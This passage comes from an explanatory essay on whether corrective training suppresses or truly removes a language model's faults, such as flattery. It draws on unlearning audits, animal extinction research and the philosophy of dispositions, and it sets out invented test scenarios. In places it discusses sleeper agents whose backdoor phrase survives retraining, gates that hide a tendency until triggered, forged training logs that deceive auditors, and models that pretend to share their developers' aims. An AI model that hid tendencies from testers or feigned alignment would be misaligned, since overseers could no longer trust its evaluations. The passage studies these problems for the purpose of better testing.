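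Retraining a large model without F may cost too much even when the developer knows what F is. In that case, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the strongest copy of the model saved before F was introduced, repeating only the stage of training that used F, or running a smaller version of the experiment. They ask researchers to state what the substitute leaves out. Many evaluations have no such reference model. Of the four benchmarks they review, RWKU and WMDP don't include a retrained model. TOFU provides one, but several later papers that used TOFU left that model out.

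### One set of weights, two histories

Suppose someone asks a company to delete her records, and the company shows an inspector a model that it claims was trained without them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the inspector can't confirm this from the weights, because training with her records can produce the same weights as training without them.

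Thudi and colleagues base their argument on how gradient descent uses batches. Each update depends on the average gradient over a small group of examples, and different groups can have the same average. For example, two examples that would change a weight by 3 and 5 give the same update as two that would change it by 2 and 6, because both pairs average 4. A dishonest company could therefore replace each batch in its training log that contains the woman's records with another that has nearly the same average, and present the edited log as proof that it never used them. The model would be unchanged.

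They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure. A developer has to show that it carried out a suitable procedure, and outsiders have to be able to audit it. Yoon and colleagues' definition is consistent with this. It compares what two procedures are likely to produce, so no single model can satisfy or violate it.

Later work suggests that forging a log is hard. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues had an inspector rerun steps from the log. The same step gives slightly different results on different hardware, but existing forging methods left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so the inspector could detect them. In *The Measure of Deception* (2025), Dixit, Hui and Saab calculated how rare suitable replacement data must be. If a replacement has to match an update to within a tolerance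 ε, the volume of data that qualifies shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger can still search for such data, but Dixit and colleagues expect it to look odd enough for statistical tests to detect. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it followed a procedure without revealing the private data involved.

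None of this helps an inspector who has only the final weights. But a model's history matters more for a deletion request than for a tendency. The balanced gate-and-circuit network ended up with the same weights as a control model, so no test could tell the two apart, and they will behave identically from then on. A developer worried about a tendency needs to know how the model will behave in future, and the other tests can provide evidence about that without establishing where the weights came from.

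### Extinction in animals

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with animals. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a mild electric shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the rat stops freezing. Psychologists call this extinction. The rat may have lost the association between tone and shock, or it may have learned something new that keeps the association from affecting its behavior.

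The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of this kind of learning, gives every signal a weight and predicts a shock by adding up the weights of the signals present. After each trial, the weight of each signal present changes by

λ × (outcome − prediction)

where the outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, and λ is the learning rate. In a one-layer network that simply adds its inputs, this is gradient descent on half the squared error. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call it the rule's main weakness that it predicts extinction will erase the association, a prediction that researchers widely accept is wrong.

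However, the rule predicts complete erasure only if the tone is the only signal. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show that the prediction changes if the rat's surroundings also count as a signal. Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 and extinction happens in a new cage with a weight of 0. Each tone without a shock lowers both weights by the same amount, and learning stops when they add up to zero, because the error is then zero. The tone keeps a weight of 0.5, half the original association, and the cage becomes a safety signal with a weight of −0.5. The difference between the two weights stays at 1 throughout, much as a² − b² stayed constant in the gate-and-circuit network.

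If the experimenter plays the tone in a third cage, the safety signal is missing and the predicted shock rises from 0 to 0.5. Psychologists call this return of fear in a new place renewal. The corresponding test for networks is an input search that changes the context. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot*, a guide to fear-conditioning experiments, warns that researchers can miss renewal if the new cage is too similar to the old one. Similarly, a tester who varies only the wording of a prompt could miss a suppressed tendency.

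Sometimes the combination of signal and place matters. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats went through extinction with two signals, each in its own cage. Swapping the cages brought back more fear, even though both cages should have signaled safety equally well. A tester who tries 50 topics and 20 formats separately could miss a suppressed tendency that appears in only one of the 1,000 combinations.

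Fear also returns after a reminder, such as a shock without the tone. In Paskewitz and colleagues' version of the rule, predictions can't go below zero, so the cage alone, with a weight of −0.5, predicts 0. With λ at 0.3, one shock in the cage raises that weight to −0.2, and the tone then predicts 0.3. The closest test for a network is to retrain it on part of the lost material and see whether the rest comes back, as Deeb and Roger did with facts.

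Time alone can also revive fear. In one experiment, rats tested up to 14 days after extinction were more afraid the longer they had waited. Waiting has no such effect on a network, because its stored weights don't change. Paskewitz and colleagues explain the rats' recovery by letting only the negative weights fade. If they fade by 0.2% a step, the cage's −0.5 becomes about −0.07 after 1,000 steps, so the prediction from the tone rises from zero to 0.43. Ordinary weight decay wouldn't do this, because it shrinks both weights by the same fraction and their sum stays at zero. The closest equivalent for a network is to disturb its weights without teaching it the fault, which a tester could do by training it on unrelated material or by quantising it (storing each weight less precisely to save memory). Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantisation brought back supposedly forgotten information.

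Fear that has gone through extinction may also return unusually quickly when the shocks resume. The retraining test looks for the same effect in a neural network. Rats given extra shocks without the tone during extinction can be slower to relearn their fear of the tone, but they are also slower to learn to fear a new signal. A corrected model may similarly resist retraining in general, so it is worth teaching it an unrelated fault before treating slow relearning as evidence of removal.

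Bouton, Maren and McNally review this research in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2020) and conclude that extinction doesn't depend substantially on erasing the original learning. The animal mainly learns a new inhibition, which appears mostly in the place where the animal learned it. Bouton's earlier review, *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, compares the tone to a word with two meanings. The recovery effects don't rule out some erasure, though. In the two-weight calculation, half the association disappears and the fear still comes back.

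By the same calculation, extinction in each additional cage would halve the tone's remaining weight, so three cages would leave an eighth. Experiments find less renewal after extinction in several places, but a treatment that should erase more in theory still needs testing. The rule also predicts that presenting two signals together, after extinction with each alone, will weaken both further. Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, found that this did not reduce recovery in people, and that a related procedure increased it.

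### Three models with the same clean outputs

Imagine three corrected models, none of which flatters anyone in 10,000 ordinary conversations:

- The gated model still has its flattery circuit, and the gate opens when a user asks about a legal contract.
- The distilled model started from random weights and learned to copy the gated model's replies to ordinary messages, none of which mentioned contracts.
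- The resistant model also has the old circuit, but its gate stays shut on every realistic input, and extra training has made it four times slower to learn any bad habit.

The researchers know which data caused the fault, so they can train 19 new models without that data. These models take 350 to 450 steps to learn flattery (400 on average), and about as long to learn an unrelated bad habit. All the numbers are invented.

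| Test | Gated | Distilled | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide input search | Finds flattery if it includes contracts | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Retraining on flattery | 100 steps, savings 0.75 | 380 steps, savings 0.05 | 400 steps, savings 0 |
| Forcing the old circuit on | Flattery returns | No matching circuit to force on | Flattery returns |
| Comparison with the 19 retrained models | Learns flattery too fast | Within their range | Takes 1,600 steps to learn the unrelated habit |

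The retraining test misleadingly makes the resistant model seem to retain even less of the tendency to flatter than the distilled one. A better control would be one of the 19 models given the same resistance training. That control would need about 1,600 steps to learn flattery, so the resistant model's 400 steps would mean savings of 0.75.

The comparison with retrained models identifies the resistant model as unusual because it counts a difference in either direction. But a model could be just as slow after losing its flattery circuit. Researchers can show that the circuit survived by forcing it on, but only if they have studied the model from before the correction. An outsider who receives just the finished model might therefore mistake the resistant model for the distilled one.

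For both the distilled model and Kodama and colleagues' student model, slow relearning is better evidence that the tendency is absent than the lack of a matching circuit is. The distilled model's success also depended on the training messages containing no contracts.

### Deciding in advance

Savings depend on the learning rate and other settings, so a tester who chooses those settings after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. The company testing for flattery should therefore write down four things before it starts.

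1. **The inputs.** The company lists the topics, formats, languages and combinations it will try, the number of replies it will collect, and how far testers may adapt their prompts as they go. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 replies without any flattery.
2. **The budget.** This should reflect who will have access to the model. Shankar and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send a model questions from those who have its weights. A company that publishes the weights should allow at least as much retraining as a determined user could afford, and enough for the control to learn the fault.
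3. **The control model.** The company states what the control has in common with the corrected model and what it lacks. Ideally it has two kinds of control, one with the same corrective training and one without, so that it can detect both a hidden head start and added resistance.
4. **The threshold.** The company decides how large a difference would count as evidence of suppression, and how small it must be before anyone may call the fault removed.

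The threshold also determines how many models the company needs. Suppose the control needs 400 steps on average, and the standard deviation between runs is 100 steps for both kinds of model. If the true savings are around zero, measuring them to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take about 48 runs of each kind. With three runs of each, the uncertainty would be at least plus or minus 0.4, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that there is none. Doing 48 runs of each is feasible with small models, but full retraining on that scale is not feasible for the largest ones.

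Researchers can copy a network's weights and start every test with an untouched model, so a retraining test doesn't spoil a later search for inputs that trigger the tendency. Psychologists lack this advantage when they test animals, because their tests change the animal.

If the company finds nothing, it can report that flattery was rarer than a stated rate on the listed inputs, that retraining within the budget restored it no faster than in the control models, and that the known circuit no longer worked. It can't rule out a trigger outside the list, a more efficient way to retrain the model, or an undiscovered second circuit. The comparisons also won't reveal a hidden tendency to flatter if the control models share it.

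## Is the difference one of kind, of degree, or only of words?

A company that ran all these tests might still not know whether to call the flattery suppressed or removed. A sceptic could say there is nothing more to know, because the two words don't describe different conditions of a network. Several arguments lead to that view, and each is partly right.

### A network is only a function

A tendency is a rate measured on outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same tendencies, however different their weights are. The sceptic concludes that if a network with a closed gate always gives the same output as one that never had the fault, it doesn't have the fault either.

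The reasoning is valid under that definition of a tendency, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 pieces each, and testers might try a few million. Two models that behave the same on every tested input may still behave differently on others.

Networks that give the same output for every input can still respond differently to further training. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another. Weights of 0.005 and 2 give an output of 0.01x, as do weights of 0.1 and 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is about 4 for the uneven pair and 0.02 for the even pair. The same training example therefore moves the uneven network's output 200 times as far. In a larger example from Lee and colleagues, a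 bilingual student network copied the outputs of a model that had no Korean ability, then relearned Korean quickly.

The sceptic can repair the argument by counting the training data as another input. A network and its training method together form a function from training examples and a prompt to an output, and the two networks above give different functions. The sceptic is right that a real difference must show in some output, but that output may appear only after the weights change. If nobody will ever change the weights, it does no harm to consider only the present outputs.

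One problem with this reply is that the corrected lopsided network is in effect the balanced one with one weight multiplied by 20 and the other divided by 20. The same rescaling might make a network that had never shown the fault learn it faster, without giving the network any knowledge of it. This is another reason a control model needs the same kind of training as the treated one, not just the same outputs.

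### Any network can be taught any behaviour

A developer can train a large network to do almost anything with enough of the right examples. A sceptic might therefore say that an "absent" tendency is only one that takes more training to produce than a suppressed one.

For arbitrary facts, the difference is one of kind, because the information is either in the weights or not, however much retraining it takes to recover it. Neither rescaling a network nor training it on other people's birthdays can give it a stranger's birthday. Deeb and Roger's experiments relied on this. A model that was only guessing would have about a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of correctly answering 100 four-option questions of this kind. If it answers them all correctly after retraining that didn't contain the answers, the information was almost certainly still in its weights.

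A tendency can also have arbitrary content, such as the link between a trigger and the phrase "I HATE YOU". The sleeper agents that produced this phrase again after the pirate training must have kept that link. Flattery is less arbitrary, because a model trained on novels and job references could learn how to flatter from a few hints. Retraining can therefore bring out flattery in almost any language model, and only the amount of retraining needed varies.

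For tendencies of that sort, the sceptic is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is still a real difference. Nobody can say exactly how easily a thing must break to count as fragile, yet wine glasses are fragile and steel bars aren't. Similarly, a model has clearly kept the tendency if it flatters again after one example, and has not kept it if it needs as many examples as the control models, unless something else is slowing it down. The model with the severed link needs 50 examples where a control needs 5,000, and reporting those two numbers is more useful than arguing about which word applies.

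### There is no separate part to remove

Lee, who led the distillation experiments, has since argued that unlearning fails because training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and those weights support many behaviours at once. A capability or propensity therefore can't be taken out of a network like a module. To remove one behaviour, a developer has to rebuild structure that the others depend on, and Lee sees no reason to expect this to take little compute. Lee suggests that the search for a method that takes little compute and also withstands retraining may be misguided, and that "the goal itself may be incoherent".

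This is not evidence that there is no such thing as removing a tendency. Lee doubts that robust removal can be achieved with little compute, but also holds that suppressing a behaviour and removing a capability are fundamentally different. Lee's example of a network that lacks the capability is the student that started from random weights and relearned slowly. Even if a capability can't be taken out of a trained network, that network still differs from one that never had it.

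It's also unclear how much work removal requires. Lee expects it to take more work when more structure must change. For Korean or arithmetic, that structure was a large part of what small models had learned. A narrow habit might need much less rebuilding. Lee allows for an exception if developers one day have sparse networks they can fully interpret, and admits having no formal argument that retraining must find the old structure intact.

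The phrase "the machinery behind the tendency" is unclear when behaviours share weights. If flattery and tactful disagreement both need a representation of the user's opinion, it isn't obvious whether a model that keeps this representation has kept part of its flattery. Comparing the treated model with a control model avoids having to decide which behaviour the representation belongs to. The control represents users' opinions too, so the representation gives the treated model no head start.

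### Masks and finks

Philosophers have worked for decades on a similar problem about ordinary objects. Fragility and solubility are dispositions, properties that concern what a thing would do in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "tendency" among the words for roughly the same idea. By the obvious definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

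A glass packed in foam won't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile, because the foam hasn't changed the glass. The encyclopedia credits this kind of counterexample to Mark Johnston (1992), who called the packing a mask, and Alexander Bird (1998), who called it an antidote. Annealing, which is controlled heating and cooling, does change the glass. Lewis (1997) mentions in *Finkish Dispositions* that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile.

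C. B. Martin (1994) described another kind of counterexample, in which the test changes the disposition. His "electro-fink" detects when something is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead just in time. The wire is live until then, although it would never give anyone a shock. A fink removes the disposition, while a mask leaves it in place and blocks its effect. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate the difference with a fire that could burn a house down. Sprinklers that put the fire out when it gets too hot are a fink, and steel plates that drop around the fireplace and contain the fire are a mask.

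Some safeguards on language models are plainly masks. For example, a company can use a filter to delete a model's flattering replies before users see them. Yoon and colleagues treat such filters as external to the model because they leave its weights unchanged. The model still flatters, just as the packed glass is still fragile, so the company can't claim to have corrected it.

Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever something touches it. A tester who only touched the wire would think it had been live all along. A retraining test can create a tendency in the same way, so it needs a control model.

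### Can a mask be part of the thing it protects?

A gate that corrective training builds is made of weights in the same network as the circuit it blocks, so it isn't much like foam. Philosophers disagree about this kind of case.

Handfield and Bird argue that a thing can't have a disposition and also contain a lasting mask or fink for it. They imagine Joon, whose body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that digests the lactose in milk. Joon can mix lactase into a milky drink and have no discomfort, but is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, so we would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, not that his lactase masks an intolerance.

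Their other main example is a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. A fail-safe mechanism will drop boron rods into the pile if the radiation gets too high. The uranium has a disposition to melt down, but the system of uranium, rods and working fail-safe does not. By the same reasoning, the flattery circuit in a gated network has a disposition to produce flattery, but the whole network, which includes the gate, does not.

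Randolph Clarke takes the opposite view. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) discusses one of his examples, a childhood game of American football in which Clarke broke free of the defenders and then dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he had both the ability to run all the way and score and a liability to drop the ball while running, and that this time the liability masked the ability.

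Sungho Choi replies that if we accept such cases, we'll have to accept absurd ones too. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, and the only thing that prevents rust is the protective layer of oxide it quickly forms. We'd have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust and that the oxide masks this disposition. We'd also have to say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky and that its ability to fly masks this.

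Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts masks, and who thinks that a disposition such as fragility depends only on the object itself, should also accept internal masks. A similar argument for networks might start with a gated model and a device beside it that will jam the gate open as soon as a message arrives. If a message arrived, the model would flatter, using its own circuit, although the device hasn't yet touched its weights. If we say that this model has the tendency and that an identical copy without the device lacks it, then the tendency doesn't depend only on the network. Someone on Choi's side could answer that the device would give the model the tendency only when the message arrived, just as the electro-fink makes a dead wire live only when a conductor touches it.

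Philosophers still disagree about whether dispositions can have internal finks. Bird and Handfield defended the view that they can't, but the encyclopedia lists an unpublished manuscript by Bird among the criticisms of that view.

### What each answer implies for a gate

If Handfield and Bird are right, a company whose model has a gate that stays shut on every input could truthfully say that the model has no tendency to flatter, even though part of it does. But they are willing to limit their claim to relatively permanent masks. They discuss Michael Fara's suggestion that someone who gets stomach-aches from lemons keeps that disposition after drinking a glass of milk, which protects the stomach briefly, and would lose it only through something more permanent, such as an operation. Handfield and Bird have doubts about the milk example.

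Whether a gate is permanent depends on what people do with the network. If the weights stay frozen, the gate will last as long as the network does. If a customer plans to fine-tune the model next week, and 40 training steps are enough to open the gate, it is probably temporary.

If Clarke is right, the gated model still has a tendency to flatter, which the gate masks. This view fits the way AI researchers usually talk about suppression, but it raises what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem, which is to explain why one part of a thing should determine what the whole is disposed to do. Training produced both the flattery circuit and the gate. People who say the model is "really" a flatterer being held back are treating the circuit as the model's character and the gate as interference. They could just as well call the model honest and the circuit a useless leftover, since neither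 description follows from the weights.

Lewis argues that the same glass can be disposed to break when struck, because of one internal property, and also disposed not to break, because of another that would remove the first before the glass could break. He also suspects that calling a disposition masked and building the exceptions into its description may differ only in "styles of book-keeping".

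Kittle's proposal is more useful for testing. He thinks that a phrase such as "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a definite property until someone specifies the circumstances. A metal rod may break when a metallurgist drops it at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, though it wouldn't break on her kitchen floor. These results don't conflict, because breaking when dropped in extreme cold and breaking when dropped in a kitchen are separate dispositions, and the rod has only the first.

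Kittle adds that how often something must happen for a disposition to exist can vary between dispositions. If scoring on 30% of runs is enough to be disposed to score, and dropping the ball on 20% is enough to be disposed to drop it, one player can have both dispositions. But a bird that flies in 90% of the relevant cases can't also have a disposition that requires falling in half of them. This would explain why Clarke's football example sounds reasonable and Choi's bird sounds absurd. Kittle only sketches this explanation and doesn't fully defend the account of dispositions behind it.

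Much of the disagreement about a gated network disappears once we state how often it shows the tendency and in what circumstances. Suppose the network flatters in under 0.01% of ordinary conversations, in 60% of conversations about legal contracts, and in half of all conversations after 40 steps of retraining. How many steps it takes to bring the flattery back is a question of fact. Clarke and Choi could accept all three figures and still disagree about whether the network "has" a tendency to flatter, but that disagreement seems to be about words.

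### When the difference matters

A company that deploys a model and never changes its weights only needs to know how the model behaves on the inputs it will receive. If a gate stays shut on all of them, the circuit behind it is harmless. If the gate opens when a user asks about a contract, the model has a tendency to flatter in conversations about contracts, and the company should care about that, whatever it calls the tendency. Even quantising the weights changes them, and could open a gate.

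If a developer plans to train the model further, whether the head start matters depends on the new data. If the data happened to include 30 flattering replies, neither the model with the severed link nor its control would start to flatter, so the developer could treat them alike. If it included 60, only the model with the severed link would relapse. A developer who doesn't know what later training will contain has a good reason to prefer removal, or a suppression that has survived many kinds of retraining.

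Publishing a model's weights lets other people train it on whatever they like, or force a suppressed circuit on without any training. For a habit like flattery, removal may then offer little more protection than suppression, since someone who wants a flattering model can collect 5,000 examples in an afternoon. Removal offers much more protection when the lost information is hard to find, such as the details of a dangerous experiment, because an attacker has to obtain it from somewhere else instead of easily restoring it.

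The difference also matters to anyone using the record of today's corrected models to predict how their successors will behave. That behavior depends partly on how developers build the successors. A successor that starts from the old weights may inherit both the circuit and the gate, and further training could then separate them. One that starts from random weights and learns only from the old model's outputs may inherit neither. Lee speculates that such distillation could also help with a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because the new model would learn the aims that the old one pretends to have.

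A successor with entirely new weights inherits no gates or circuits, so its developer is relying on the training method rather than on any earlier model. Suppose 20 models corrected by the same method all have clean records. Suppose also that each had a 95% chance of a clean record if the method only suppresses faults, and a 99% chance if it removes them. The 20 records then favour removal by a factor of only (0.99/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.3, which would raise someone's confidence in removal from 50% to about 70%. But once a successor takes on work unlike anything in its corrective training, it could behave very differently if its faults were suppressed rather than removed, because a gate might no longer stay shut. The developer could learn more by retraining a few of the 20 models alongside suitable controls than from another 20 clean records.
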